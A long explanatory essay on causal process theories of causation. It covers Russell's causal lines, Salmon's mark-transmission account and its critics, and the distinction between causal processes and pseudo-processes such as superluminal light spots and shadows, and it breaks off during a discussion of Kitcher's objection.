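# Causal process theories of causation: Russell, Salmon, Skyrms and Dowe on causal processes and pseudo-processes

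## Causal processes and pseudo-processes: the distinction and why physics needs it

Causal process theories hold that causation consists of physical processes, such as a ball in flight or a pulse of light, and the interactions between them, such as a collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* traces the approach to Bertrand Russell, who in 1948 wrote of "causal lines" along which we can infer some events from others. Wesley Salmon published a much fuller theory in 1984, in which a causal process is one that can transmit a mark, a local change such as a red tint in a beam of light. Brian Skyrms suggested in 1980, and Phil Dowe argued in detail from 1992, that a causal process is instead one that has a conserved quantity, such as energy or electric charge.

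All of these theories have to explain why a moving shadow is not a causal process. A shadow gliding along a wall keeps its shape and follows a smooth path, and anyone who watches it for a second can predict roughly where it will be in the next. But the shadow at one moment does nothing to produce the shadow a moment later. Philosophers in this tradition call this a pseudo-process, and much of their disagreement is about what distinguishes it from a causal process.

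### Events first or processes first

Most philosophical work on causation starts from events and treats causation as a relation between them, such as the relation between the striking of a match and the flame. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, lists features that common sense and science both attach to this relation, including that it holds between distinct events, that it runs in only one direction, and that whether it holds depends on what happens at the two events and in the region between them. One old account of what more it takes for one event to cause another, drawn from David Hume's remarks, has three conditions: the cause must touch the effect in space and time, the effect must come later, and events like the first must regularly be followed by events like the second. Thomas Reid objected in the eighteenth century that on this account night causes day.

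A moving spot of light is a purer example of the same problem. When a lighthouse beam sweeps across a wall, each patch lights up just before the adjacent one, and this happens on every turn of the lamp. All three conditions are met, but the lighting of one patch does not cause the lighting of the next.

Process theorists begin with processes and interactions. Salmon (2000), in *Causation*, recommends describing these without the words "cause" and "effect" and bringing the two words back only at the end. He does not deny that events cause other events. His view, as the handbook chapter *Causal Process Theories* explains, is that one event causes another only because of more basic facts about processes and interactions. Salmon liked to quote the logician John Venn, who proposed in 1866 that we replace the "chain of causation" with a "rope of causation".

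The change of image responds to Hume, who could find no connection between a cause and a distant effect except further causes and effects in between. In *Causal Processes in C*-Algebraic Setting*, Stergiou (2020) reconstructs Salmon's reply that adding links only multiplies the problem, because each link then needs a connection to the next. A continuous process has no next link, since there is always another point between any two of its points. Continuity removes the gaps, but it cannot be the whole answer, because a shadow's path is also continuous.

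### World lines, light cones and intersections

The theories use a few terms from relativity. In a spacetime diagram, time runs up the page and distance runs across it. An event, such as a flash, is a point. An object's history is a line, called its *world line*, which is vertical if the object stays put and tilts more the faster the object moves.

On the usual reading of relativity, no material object or signal can travel faster than light. In spacetime, the paths of light leaving an event form a cone that opens towards the future, and the paths of light arriving at the event form a second cone that opens towards the past. Together they are the event's *light cone*. Light takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, so a power cut on Earth five minutes after a solar flare lies outside the flare's light cone, and the flare cannot have caused it. Physicists call the separation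 between two such events spacelike. The separation is timelike if light could have made the trip with time to spare, and lightlike if light could only just have made it.

In these theories, a *process* is anything that keeps some constancy of character along a path through space and time. Salmon (1994) stresses in *Causality without Counterfactuals* that calling something a process does not imply that it is causal, and that its path may be timelike, lightlike or spacelike. A stone lying in a field, a sound wave and the image of a golf ball on a television screen are all processes. The definition excludes scattered space-time points with no character in common, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher named "spatiotemporal junk".

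Two processes *intersect* when they occupy the same place at the same time. An intersection, like a process, need not be causal. In *The Causal Structure of the World* (Salmon 2010), a lecture he did not live to give, Salmon asks his audience to imagine two aeroplanes whose paths cross at different altitudes. Their shadows meet on the ground, form an odd shape while they overlap, and then regain their original shapes. Had the planes been at the same altitude, the collision would have changed or destroyed both. But an intersection can fail to be causal even when both processes are causal. Two beams of light, for example, can pass through each other, interfere where they overlap, and continue unchanged. A theory of this kind must therefore distinguish causal processes from pseudo-processes, and causal intersections from non-causal ones.

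The last term, *conserved quantity*, means a quantity whose total in a closed system does not change over time. One example is momentum, which for everyday objects is mass times velocity. Suppose a billiard ball rolling at two metres a second hits another of equal mass at rest, head on and with no loss of energy. The first ball stops and the second rolls off at two metres a second, so momentum passes from one to the other while the total stays the same. Mass-energy and electric charge are also conserved quantities.

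### The rotating beacon

The standard illustration is a spotlight turning at the centre of a circular building. The two processes are a brief pulse of light travelling outwards from the lamp to the wall and a bright spot travelling around the wall.

The pulse moves at the speed of light, *c*, which is about 299,792 km per second. The speed of the spot depends on the size of the building. In one turn the spot covers the whole circumference, 2π*R* for a wall at distance *R*, so a lamp that makes *f* turns a second gives the spot a speed of

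*v* = 2π*R* × *f*.

At one turn a second and a wall ten metres away, the spot moves at about 63 metres a second. Its speed grows in proportion to the distance *R*, reaching *c* when *R* = *c*/(2π*f*). At one turn a second, that distance is about 47,700 km, roughly an eighth of the way to the Moon. Beyond it, the spot moves faster than light.

If the wall is 100,000 km away, the spot moves at about 628,000 km a second, or 2.1 times the speed of light. It travels between two places on the wall, A and B, a quarter of a turn apart, in 0.25 seconds. A radio message sent from A as the spot passes takes 0.47 seconds to reach B, even straight across the building. So the lighting of B lies outside the light cone of the lighting of A, and a guard at A who sees the spot pass cannot warn a guard at B in time. If the guard at A blocks the light there, the spot at B is no dimmer.

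Nothing travels along the wall from A to B, and the light that strikes B was never at A. It left the lamp a quarter of a second after the light that struck A, and each batch took a third of a second to travel out along its own radius at *c*.

A laser pointer aimed at the Moon can produce the same effect without an enormous building. The Moon covers about half a degree of our sky, and light takes about 0.0116 seconds to cross its width. If the pointer turns at about 45 degrees a second, an easy motion of the wrist, its very faint spot crosses the lunar surface faster than light would.

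### Why this leaves relativity standing

The popular version of Einstein's speed limit, that nothing travels faster than light, is false if spots of light count as things that travel. Einstein's own statement was more careful. In a 1907 article, which MathPages' *Special Relativity and Superluminal Travel* quotes, he concluded that no effect usable for "arbitrary signaling" can outrun light in a vacuum. His argument imagines an effect that runs along a strip of material at speed *W* as measured from the strip, while the strip itself slides the opposite way at speed *v*, below *c*. By the relativistic rule for adding velocities, the time the effect takes to reach an observer at distance *X* is

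*T* = *X* (1 − *Wv*/*c*²) / (*W* − *v*).

If *W* is greater than *c*, some permitted value of *v* makes *T* negative. If *W* is 2*c* and *v* is 0.6*c*, for example, a message to someone one light-second away arrives about a seventh of a second before it is sent. The University of Pittsburgh's *Einstein for Everyone* makes the same point with a tachyon, a hypothetical faster-than-light particle. One observer judges that the tachyon moves forwards in time, a faster-moving observer that it covers its whole path in an instant, and a third, faster still, that it travels into the past.

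The order in which the spot lights up patches of the distant wall depends on the observer. An observer who flies along a stretch of the wall in the spot's direction, at a little under half the speed of light or faster, will find that the patches light up in the opposite order. If one patch's lighting up caused the next, this observer would find the effect happening before its cause. The reversal is harmless because no patch depends on any other.

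Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who had attended Einstein's lectures in Berlin, drew the general conclusion in *The Philosophy of Space and Time* (1928). He called the moving spot and similar cases "unreal sequences" and argued that the speed limit applies only to causal processes, so an unreal sequence can move at any speed without breaking it. Stergiou counts this as the first attempt to define causal processes by contrast with pseudo-processes. The limit has the same scope in the physics of signalling, where Boyd, Gauthier and Narum, in *Causality in superluminal pulse propagation*, state it as a limit on information, which stays inside the light cone of the event it concerns.

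Reichenbach needed the distinction because he wanted to define the order of time using signals. According to Padovani's *Genidentity and Topology of Time*, his 1924 system counts event B as later than event A at the same place if a chain of signals could leave at A and return at B. The system also includes an axiom that no such chain leaves and returns at the same moment. If spots moving faster than light counted as signals, the axiom would fail, because the direction in which such a spot runs depends on the observer, so a chain of spots could return at the moment it left. Reichenbach therefore defined a signal as a process that, if marked at its start, shows the mark at its end.

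The ban on faster-than-light influence is a further principle that does not follow from the constancy of *c* alone. *Reconsidering Relativistic Causality* (2007) emphasises that a speed can be the same for all observers without being the greatest speed at which signals travel, and that a faster-than-light influence need not allow an effect to loop back into its own cause's past. Reichenbach's distinction would survive without the ban. If someone found a faster-than-light signal, some spots of light would still carry no signal, and physicists would still need to distinguish them from signals.

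### Shadows, rulers and waves

Shadows behave like spots of light. If a moth flies past a small lamp at a distance of ten centimetres, its shadow on a wall ten metres from the lamp moves about a hundred times as fast as the moth. If the wall is far enough away, the shadow moves faster than light.

The moving crossing point of two rulers is a pseudo-process that doesn't involve light. If you lay one long ruler across another at a slight angle, hold one still and push the other sideways, the point where their edges cross moves along the fixed ruler at the speed of the push divided by the sine of the angle. At one degree, it moves about 57 times as fast as your hand, and its speed grows without limit as the angle shrinks toward zero. Meanwhile, one ruler moves only as fast as your hand and the other stays still.

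A short burst of waves, or wave packet, has two speeds. The *phase velocity* is the speed of the individual crests, and the *group velocity* is the speed of the hump they form together. In a hollow metal waveguide, the product of the two speeds is *c*², so if the hump travels at 0.8 times the speed of light, the crests travel at 1.25 times the speed of light. Each crest forms at the back of the packet, moves forward through it and dies away at the front. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the movement at the phase velocity as a pseudo-process and the movement at the group velocity as a causal process, and notes that both support reliable predictions. This is a problem for attempts to identify causal processes by their predictability.

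The pairing works for ordinary media but can fail in materials that strongly absorb or amplify light near the pulse's own frequency, where physicists have obtained group velocities of about 300 times *c*. No signal outruns light in these experiments. The peak that comes out early grows from the front edge of the pulse, which had already arrived, so by Reichenbach's reasoning the peak's motion is a pseudo-process. Physicists therefore cannot conclude that a motion carries influence just because its speed is a group velocity.

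### What a theory has to explain

Some pseudo-processes can be recognised by their speed, and this may be the easiest way to see the distinction. Pruss (2007), in *Processes, Marks and Light-Spots*, uses speed this way when he contrasts a spotlight's disc on a wall with the flow of a river. But the distinction cannot consist in speed, because the spot on the ten-metre wall moves at 63 metres a second, slower than many aeroplanes, and is no more causal than the faster spot. Relativity shows that there must be a distinction but leaves open what it is. Quezada and Pavez, in *Not only causation in the physical world*, make a related objection to accounts that base the distinction on whether a thing stays the same thing over time. They argue that special relativity gives no particular reason to draw the line there. They seem right, since a limit on signals does not settle which objects persist,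 so such accounts need support from elsewhere.

So a process theory must explain what the pulse has or does that the spot does not, at any speed. It must also distinguish the intersection of colliding planes from that of their crossing shadows without simply relying on the word "cause". *Causal Processes and Interactions* (2004) credits Salmon with extraordinary clarity about what causal processes and interactions are, despite the difficulty of finding an exact criterion, and complains that philosophers have paid far less attention to what they are useful for.

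Causal processes are supposed, above all, to make sense of the everyday claim that one event caused another. Salmon finds two basic patterns behind such claims. In the first, a single interaction changes the processes that meet in it, as when one billiard ball sets another rolling. Which change we call "the effect" depends on our interests. A billiards player attends to the ball that was struck, while a pool player attends to the cue ball if it has dropped into a pocket. In the second pattern, a process links two interactions, as when a child hits a baseball that flies through the air and breaks a window.

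But suppose the child sees what is coming and shouts "Oh, no!", and the sound reaches the window at the same instant as the ball. The sound wave is a causal process that runs from the child to the glass and delivers a little momentum, yet the shout did not break the window. Salmon rules out the shout by checking the momentum, since a sound wave carries far too little to account for the flying glass. It is harder to say whether this kind of check can always identify the cause that mattered.

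## Russell's causal lines: processes as what makes inference possible

Russell had once wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause". In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1912) called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose it does no harm. The law he meant is that for any event *e*₁ there is an event *e*₂ and a time interval τ such that, whenever *e*₁ occurs, *e*₂ follows after τ.

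Russell's main difficulty with this law was the interval between cause and effect. It cannot be zero, because there are always more instants between any two. But if some time passes, something can happen in it that prevents the effect. For example, after someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake might wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to count the absence of earthquakes, and of everything else that might interfere, as part of the cause. A cause that detailed will almost certainly never happen again, so a law about what follows whenever it happens is useless.

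Russell thought physics does without such laws. Newton's theory of gravitation consists of differential equations, which relate the positions of bodies to their accelerations. Given the positions of the planets at two instants, an astronomer can calculate their positions at any earlier or later instant equally well, and nothing in the calculation corresponds to a cause or an effect. A later version of this view is still popular among philosophers of science. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* describes "neo-Russellians" as holding that causation exists only at higher levels and not in fundamental physics.

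In 1912, Russell already saw that scientists could not discover laws if everything in the universe mattered equally. If gravity grew stronger with distance, the most distant stars would affect the planets' motions most. The world might be just as lawful as it is now, but we could never find the law. So he defined a "relatively isolated" system as one that behaves in the same way, within some margin of error, whatever the rest of the universe is like. The Earth is relatively isolated with respect to falling stones but not tides. Russell thought such systems useful for finding laws but gave them "no theoretical importance in the finished structure of a science".

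### Why Russell came back to causation

Thirty years later he gave isolation a much larger role. In 1944 he began lecturing at Cambridge on inferences whose premises, even when true, make the conclusion only probable. Nearly all inferences in science and daily life are of this kind. The lectures led to *Human Knowledge* (1948), and Russell looked back on the work in *My Philosophical Development* (1959). In his 1912 paper he had taken induction, or generalising from past cases, for granted, but he now believed that unrestricted induction leads to false conclusions more often than true ones. Chibeni (2001) likewise connects Russell's new treatment of causation with a change in his view of scientific knowledge.

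Russell took the problem from John Maynard Keynes's work on probability. Let *p* be the probability of a generalisation before we have any evidence for it, and let *q* be the chance of seeing *n* favourable cases in a row if the generalisation is false. After *n* favourable cases and no unfavourable ones, its probability is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose the generalisation's initial probability, *p*, is only 0.01, and each new case has a 90 per cent chance of being favourable even if the generalisation is false. A hundred favourable cases then raise its probability to about 0.997. But if *p* is zero, the probability stays zero however many cases we collect. This is a serious problem because, as Russell had pointed out in 1912, infinitely many formulae fit the past as well as the law of gravitation does but give different predictions for the future. If they all have the same initial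 probability, that probability must be zero.

Something must therefore make certain generalisations more credible than others at the outset. Russell's answer was a set of postulates about what the world is usually like, and the central one concerns *causal lines*. In *Human Knowledge*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, a causal line is a series of events in which we can infer something about some members from others "without having to know anything about the environment". Qualities and structure may stay constant or change gradually along such a line, but not suddenly by a large amount.

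Russell kept much of his 1912 position. He still thought that advanced science has no use for "cause" in the philosophers' sense, and he still counted differential equations among the real causal laws. In 1912 he had already described the essential function of causality as inference from events at some times to events at others. But he had then regarded isolation as a lucky circumstance that helps scientists get started, and he now argued that it was a principle without which they could know nothing. His reason was that we cannot know everything, so we can know something only if we can do so without knowing everything else.

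### Where was the ball?

Suppose a camera takes two pictures of a thrown ball a tenth of a second apart. In the first, the ball is 10 metres from a post and 3.00 metres above level ground. In the second, it is 11.5 metres from the post and 3.10 metres up. Where was the ball a tenth of a second before the first picture?

The simplest guess is that it moved steadily in a straight line. It gained 1.5 metres of distance and 0.10 metres of height between the pictures, so we subtract the same amounts and estimate that it was 8.5 metres from the post and 2.90 metres up. Gravity makes the path curve, and near the Earth's surface this lowers the estimated height by 9.8 × 0.1², or about 0.10 metres, to 2.80 metres.

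We did not need to know who threw the ball or what lay beyond the edge of the picture, but we did need the strength of gravity, so Russell's phrase about knowing nothing of the environment is too strong for the exact answer. But his definition requires only that we can infer *something*. Someone who did not know whether the pictures came from the Earth or the Moon could use the straight-line guess and still be right to within about ten centimetres.

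The inference can fail. If a player hit the ball just before the first picture, it had been somewhere else. Russell allowed for this by claiming only that the world is usually orderly in the way the inference requires.

### The five postulates

The postulates, in the wording of 1959, all state what happens often or probably. Each supports a different kind of inference.

1. *Quasi-permanence.* Given any event, there is very often a similar event close by a moment earlier or later. This permits us to believe in lasting things, and so to believe that Mount Everest is still there when nobody is looking at it. Russell regarded it as a kind of replacement for Newton's first law, on which a body left to itself keeps moving as it was.
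2. *Separable causal lines.* It is often possible to form a series of events in which one or two members tell us something about all the rest. With this we can draw conclusions from partial knowledge, as we did with the ball. Russell's own examples are waves of sound and light, which last well enough to inform us about distant events. He thought this postulate perhaps the most important of the five.
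3. *Spatio-temporal continuity.* When two separated events are causally connected, there are intermediate links between them. If you see your cat on the hearth-rug and later in the doorway, you may conclude that it crossed the space between. Russell wondered whether this was true by definition, since we work out how events are arranged in space and time partly from their causal connections.
4. *Structure.* When complex events with similar structures are grouped around a centre, they usually come, along causal lines, from an event with that structure at the centre. A whole audience's similar experiences thus point to a single performance on the stage. The events need share only a pattern. A broadcast voice becomes a radio wave, which sounds like nothing at all, and then becomes a voice again.
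5. *Analogy.* Suppose we have reason to think that A causes B whenever we can observe both. Then if we observe A and cannot check for B, B is probably there. The reverse inference, from B to A, is also allowed. Russell wanted this mainly to justify our belief that other people have minds.

*The Development of Russell's Structural Postulates* (2022) traces the structural postulates from Russell's earlier book *The Analysis of Matter* to *Human Knowledge*, and finds continuity in his thought along with some confusion in the successive formulations. Russell was not very confident in the exact wording of his five postulates. He thought that together they were enough, but suspected that fewer might do.

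Russell also did not claim to prove them. He collected inferences that nobody seriously doubts, such as the one about the cat, and asked what would have to be true for those inferences to be sound. He accepted that he had no answer to a thoroughgoing sceptic who replies that they may not be sound, and thought that nobody who starts from scepticism gets anywhere.

### Things as strings of events

Russell also used causal lines to explain how a thing stays the same thing over time. An older explanation relied on *substance*, something that underlies a thing's qualities and remains while they change. Russell rejected substance. On his view, a ball is a series of events, and the ball that leaves the thrower's hand is the same ball that lands because both events belong to one causal line.

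This account handles change well. A human body exchanges its atoms for others over the years and remains the same body. Quasi-permanence requires similarity only between neighbouring events, so a woman of seventy need not look much like the baby she once was, provided she changed gradually. Eames explains that, just as a continuous series of events makes up a lasting object, a continuous series of perceptions from a shifting point of view makes up a lasting observer.

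Russell wrote that the events in a string have "a certain kind of causal connection with each other", so it would be circular to explain causal connection by saying that the events lie on one causal line. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, warns process theorists against this, and argues that Russell avoids it only because he defines "causal" by what we can infer. On Froeyman's reading, the basic ingredients of Russell's world are events, time and regularities, and Russell has no theory of what causation itself is.

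Dowe (2000), in *Process Theories of Causation*, credits Russell's causal lines with capturing *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier state is responsible for its own later state. For example, the motion of a spacecraft drifting through empty space explains its motion a minute later, though nothing has pushed it in between. Theories on which causation is always a transfer from one thing to another cannot account for this. Dowe seems right that Russell picked out an important kind of case. But Froeyman's point still holds, because a definition in terms of inference does not explain what connects the spacecraft's earlier states to its later ones.

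### Salmon's objections

Salmon objected that Russell had defined causal processes by what people can know, when nearly all such processes have nothing to do with people. Light, for example, crossed the universe for billions of years before anyone existed to infer anything from it. Russell's own earlier standards lend the objection some support, since in 1912 he dismissed a dictionary's definition of "cause" partly because it referred to the thought or perception of a process rather than the process itself.

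Russell has a fairly good reply. We can draw inferences along a beam of light because its stages resemble one another, and they would do so even if nobody existed. The postulate of quasi-permanence does not mention a knower. One could also remove human beings from the definition of a causal line, with little loss to Russell, by requiring that some events in the series make others probable across a wide range of surroundings.

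Salmon's more damaging objection is that the rewritten definition would still count shadows as causal lines. Suppose the sun is directly overhead when the camera takes its two pictures. The ball's shadow is 10 metres from the post in the first and 11.5 metres from it in the second, so we can infer that it was 8.5 metres away a tenth of a second before the first. This inference is as good as the one about the ball, and simpler, because the shadow stays on the ground and needs no correction for gravity. Salmon therefore found Russell's causal lines useful for conveying what a process is, but not for separating causal processes from pseudo-processes.

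In one version of the definition, Russell said that the inference must hold "whatever may be happening elsewhere". A defender might use this condition to exclude shadows, since a ball's shadow stops when someone catches the ball, even though nobody has touched the shadow. But the catch also ruins our prediction about the ball. The defender could add that a hand has to reach the ball to stop it, but can stop the shadow without reaching it. This difference is real, but stating it requires the idea of one thing acting on another, which a theory of causation is supposed to explain.

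One of Russell's examples of an inference that no sane person questions is that your shadow, which jumps when you jump, has a causal connection with your body. But his definition also puts the shadow's successive positions on one causal line, and he wrote that when two events belong to one line, we may say that the earlier causes the later. It follows that the shadow's position at one moment causes its position at the next, which is false.

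An example in *Human Knowledge* raises a further difficulty. Two clouds of glowing gas of the same element emit light at the same wavelengths, known as spectral lines. If you have measured the wavelengths from one cloud, you can infer those from the other, even though neither cloud has affected the other. So a sound inference does not always follow a causal line. This one depends on a law about how atoms of that element emit light. Russell can deal with the case by requiring continuity, since no chain of similar neighbouring events runs from one cloud to the other. But this requirement does not help him with the shadow, which moves along the ground without a break.

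In Russell's defence, he was trying to justify scientific inference, and for that purpose it hardly matters that shadows qualify as causal lines. We do predict where shadows will go, and a theory of sound prediction ought to explain why we may. His account of identity can tolerate them too, since we talk about the same shadow moving across a lawn. The defence fails where Russell says that earlier events on a line cause later ones. His theory is also incomplete as an account of inference, because scientists want to know what will happen if they interfere with something as well as if they leave it alone. Knocking the ball sideways changes where it lands, whereas a plank laid in the path of its shadow bends the shadow only during the crossing, after which it continues along the ground as before.

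## Salmon's first theory: a causal process can transmit a mark

Wesley Salmon came to causal processes through his work on scientific explanation. He had earlier held that we explain an event by listing the factors that change its probability. As *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation* recounts, he soon decided that real explanations have to be causal, and from the late 1970s he developed a theory of causation to underpin these statistical relations.

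Statistics can also mislead about causes. In *Probabilistic Causality* (1980), Salmon discusses a golfer, invented by Deborah Rosen, whose ball hits a branch near the green and bounces into the hole. Hitting a branch usually makes a good score less likely. A theory on which causes always raise the probability of their effects would therefore imply that the branch did not help, even though this ball went in because it struck the branch as it did. Salmon looked instead at what connects the events. The ball's continuous path connects the tee to the branch and the branch to the hole, regardless of the probabilities.

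Salmon's full theory appeared in 1984, in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five requirements Salmon set for it. The theory had to treat causation as an objective feature of the world, which Russell's causal lines were not. It had to be contingent, describing how our world happens to work rather than how any possible world must. It had to allow for chance. It could not assume a direction of time, because Salmon wanted to leave open whether "earlier" and "later" could be defined in terms of causes. And it could not appeal to hidden powers, which Hume had looked for in causes and failed to find.

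### The red filter

Salmon (1977) first presented the core of the theory in a short paper, which he later reprinted in *Causality and Explanation* (1998). The theory starts from Reichenbach's idea that a signal is a process that can carry a mark. Reichenbach had also hoped that marks would reveal the direction of time, but Adolf Grünbaum showed that this was a mistake. Salmon used marks only to distinguish causal processes from pseudo-processes.

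Salmon's example is the rotating spotlight. If you hold a red filter in the beam near the lamp, the light turns red there, and a white card held anywhere between the filter and the wall will show red. Someone at the lamp could therefore send a message to someone at the wall. Salmon, borrowing from Longfellow's poem about Paul Revere, suggests "Red if by land and blue if by sea." If you hold the filter right against the wall instead, the spot turns red as it passes you and is white again a moment later, so someone at the wall cannot use the passing spot to send a message further round.

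Salmon required only that a causal process be *able* to transmit a mark, since most light never meets a filter. It does not need to transmit every kind of mark. Two light beams that cross leave no lasting mark on each other, but each could transmit a red tint from a filter, which is enough to make it a causal process.

You could keep the spot red all the way round by carrying the filter along the wall with it. If the lamp turns once a second and the wall is ten metres away, a filter on a motorised track could keep up. Salmon ruled this out as mark transmission by requiring that a single intervention be enough. The carried filter has to act again at each point on the wall, each time on new light. If the wall were 100,000 km away, the filter could not keep up, because it is itself a causal process and cannot outrun light.

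### Zeno's arrow and the "at-at" theory

Salmon held that a mark made at point A is transmitted to point B if it appears at B, and at every stage in between, without further intervention. On his account, transmission is nothing more than this, so it does not require the kind of power that Hume rejected, though the word may suggest it. This was also his answer to Kenneth Sayre, who had complained in 1977 that we do not properly understand a causal process until we understand how its stages are related.

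Salmon based his account of mark transmission on the modern solution to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any instant a flying arrow occupies just one place, and Zeno concluded that it never moves. The solution, which Russell defended, treats motion as a function that assigns a position to each time. If an arrow flies at 50 metres a second, it is at 50 metres after one second and at 100 metres after two. The arrow moves from the bow to the target by being *at* each point on its path *at* the corresponding time, which is why Salmon called this the "at-at" theory. We cannot ask how the arrow gets from one point to the next, because a continuous path has no next point.

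Transmission works in the same way. Suppose the filter is one metre from the lamp and the wall is ten metres away. A pulse of light reaches the filter after about 3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and the wall after about 33. The pulse transmits the red tint simply by being red at every instant from the 3rd nanosecond to the 33rd, with nothing else colouring it on the way. Salmon thought Hume could have accepted this, since anyone can check repeatedly with a white card where the red appears.

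The arrow's flight consists only of its being at certain positions at certain times, but Salmon's account of transmission also requires that nothing else intervenes. The theory needs this condition because the spot with the carried filter is also red at every point along its path. So the at-at theory removes the mystery from "transmit" only if we can define an intervention without mentioning hidden powers.

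### Cartwright's lens

Nancy Cartwright found a counterexample to the 1977 definition. Suppose you hold the filter at the wall for a moment and the passing spot turns red. Suppose also that somebody put a red lens on the lamp about 33 nanoseconds earlier, which is the time light takes to cross the ten metres to the wall. The first red light from the lamp then arrives just as you colour the spot, and the spot stays red without any further intervention at the wall. Since the mark appears at every later stage after a single local intervention, the 1977 definition implies that the spot has transmitted a mark and is therefore a causal process.

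Your filter plainly made no difference to the later colour of the spot, which would have been red anyway. To express this, Salmon had to put a *counterfactual* into his principle, that is, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The principle of mark transmission in the 1984 book has three parts:

1. If nothing interacted with the process, it would keep some characteristic *Q*, such as being white, over a stretch that includes both A and B.
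2. A single local interaction at A changes *Q* into something else, *Q**, such as being red.
3. The process then has *Q** at B and at every stage between A and B, with no additional interactions.

When all three conditions hold, the process transmits the mark from A to B. The pulse meets the conditions because it would have stayed white without the filter. The spot in Cartwright's example fails the first condition because it was about to turn red anyway. Elliott Sober pointed out that Salmon had left the words "only if" out of the principle. Without them, we could use the principle to show that a pulse of light transmits a mark, but not to show that a shadow doesn't.

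### When a meeting is an interaction

The 1984 theory has a second principle to explain the word "interaction" in the principle of mark transmission. Suppose two processes meet at a point, the first with a characteristic *Q* and the second with a characteristic *R*, and each would have kept its characteristic if they had not met. The meeting is a *causal interaction* if both characteristics change there and both changes last for some time afterwards.

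The filter and the light pass this test. The light turns from white to red, and the filter warms very slightly because it absorbs the other colours. Shadows usually fail it. For example, a moving car's shadow bends as it crosses a signpost, then immediately regains its shape.

The principle describes two processes that meet and then separate, but some interactions do not fit this description. One process becomes two when a hen lays an egg or a radioactive nucleus decays, and two become one when a snake eats a mouse. Salmon mentioned such cases in 1984 but later admitted, with some frustration, that he had not known how to deal with them.

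### Three kinds of fork

A single cause often has two effects, which we then tend to find together. Salmon called this arrangement a fork. In *Causality* (1980), he distinguished three kinds of fork and used them to explain how order arises and changes in the world.

The *conjunctive fork* comes from Reichenbach. Suppose two students in the same dormitory, Smith and Jones, fall ill on the same night after a dinner of spoiled food. Let A be Smith's illness, B be Jones's illness and C be the spoiled food, and write P(A | C) for the probability of A given C. The three events form a conjunctive fork if

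P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C).

The first two conditions require that the illnesses be independent of each other once we know whether the food was spoiled. The last two require that spoiled food make each illness more likely. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and that each student has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill after bad food and a 5 per cent chance after good food. Each is then ill on 12.5 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 1.6 per cent of nights, but both are ill on about 6.6 per cent. The food accounts for the whole difference. If you already know that dinner was spoiled, learning that Smith is ill does not change the probability that Jones is ill. Philosophers say that the common cause *screens off* each effect from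 the other.

These conditions are not enough to identify a common cause. Salmon gives an example, due to Ellis Crasnow, of a man named Brown who usually takes the 8.30 bus to his office. On the days when he takes the 7.30 bus, his secretary has already made coffee when he arrives, and a visitor comes to see him. The early bus ride, the coffee and the visit satisfy all four conditions, but the bus ride did not cause the coffee to be made or the visitor to come. The common cause was an appointment that the secretary had made by telephone the day before. Salmon's theory correctly identifies this cause because causal processes lead to the coffee and the visit from the telephone call, but not from the bus ride.

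The *interactive fork* was Salmon's own addition. A novice at pool is trying to sink the eight ball in a far corner pocket. The balls happen to lie so that if the eight ball goes in, the cue ball will go into the other far corner, and if the eight ball misses, so will the cue ball. The novice succeeds half the time. Let C be the shot, A the sinking of the eight ball and B the sinking of the cue ball. Given the shot, each ball has a probability of 0.5 of going in. If they were independent, both would go in with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But neither ever goes in without the other, so the true figure is 0.5. In an interactive fork, therefore,

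P(A and B | C) > P(A | C) × P(B | C).

Here the common cause does not screen off its effects from each other. Even if you know that the novice has taken the shot, hearing the eight ball drop raises the probability that the cue ball will drop from 0.5 to 1. This is because the balls collided, and conservation of momentum ties the direction of one to the direction of the other, whereas there was no such collision between Smith's stomach and Jones's.

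We could restore the screening-off by instead taking the common cause to be the combined motions of the two balls just after they collide. Salmon conceded this but thought the choice artificial. The shot and the two pocketed balls seem to contain everything that matters, and he thought a good theory should be able to describe the case in those terms.

In a *perfect fork*, nothing is left to chance. If an expert who never misses takes the same shot, each ball goes in with probability 1, and so do both together. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the equation for a conjunctive fork now holds, even though the balls still collide. In such cases we cannot tell from the probabilities which kind of fork it is.

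Salmon had already noticed that probabilities were a poor way to define an interaction. In a note in his 1984 book, he called the statistical characterisation "inadvisable", and his principle of causal interaction does not mention probability. In *Wesley Salmon's Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory*, Dowe (1992) agreed that the forks do not serve the purpose Salmon gave them. He also charged that the theory is circular, that it is too vague at a crucial point, and that Salmon had not shown that it avoids hidden powers.

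### Is the theory circular?

In Dowe's summary of the theory, a mark is a change that an interaction makes to a process, and a causal interaction is one that marks both processes involved. The two definitions seem to depend on each other.

Salmon replied in 1994 by reordering the definitions. He began with processes and their intersections, which involve no causal ideas. He then defined a mark as any alteration that occurs at a single local intersection, even one that vanishes at once, like the bend in the car's shadow. A process transmits a mark over a stretch if the mark appears at every point of it "in the absence of interactions". A causal interaction is an intersection at which both processes are altered and both transmit the alteration. Finally, a causal process is one that can transmit a mark.

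Salmon believed that this removed the circle, but it seems to leave a smaller one. He wrote in the same article that by "interaction" he always meant "causal interaction". If so, transmission is defined in terms of causal interaction, which is itself defined in terms of transmission. The original 1984 principle avoids this problem because it mentions only changes that last for a while and would not have happened if the processes had not met. So Salmon could escape the circle, but only by relying on counterfactuals.

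### Do the counterfactuals do all the work?

Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that this reliance on counterfactuals had changed the nature of the theory. In a passage Salmon quotes, Kitcher calls the counterfactuals "the heart of the theory" and says the processes and interactions are "in principle, dispensable".

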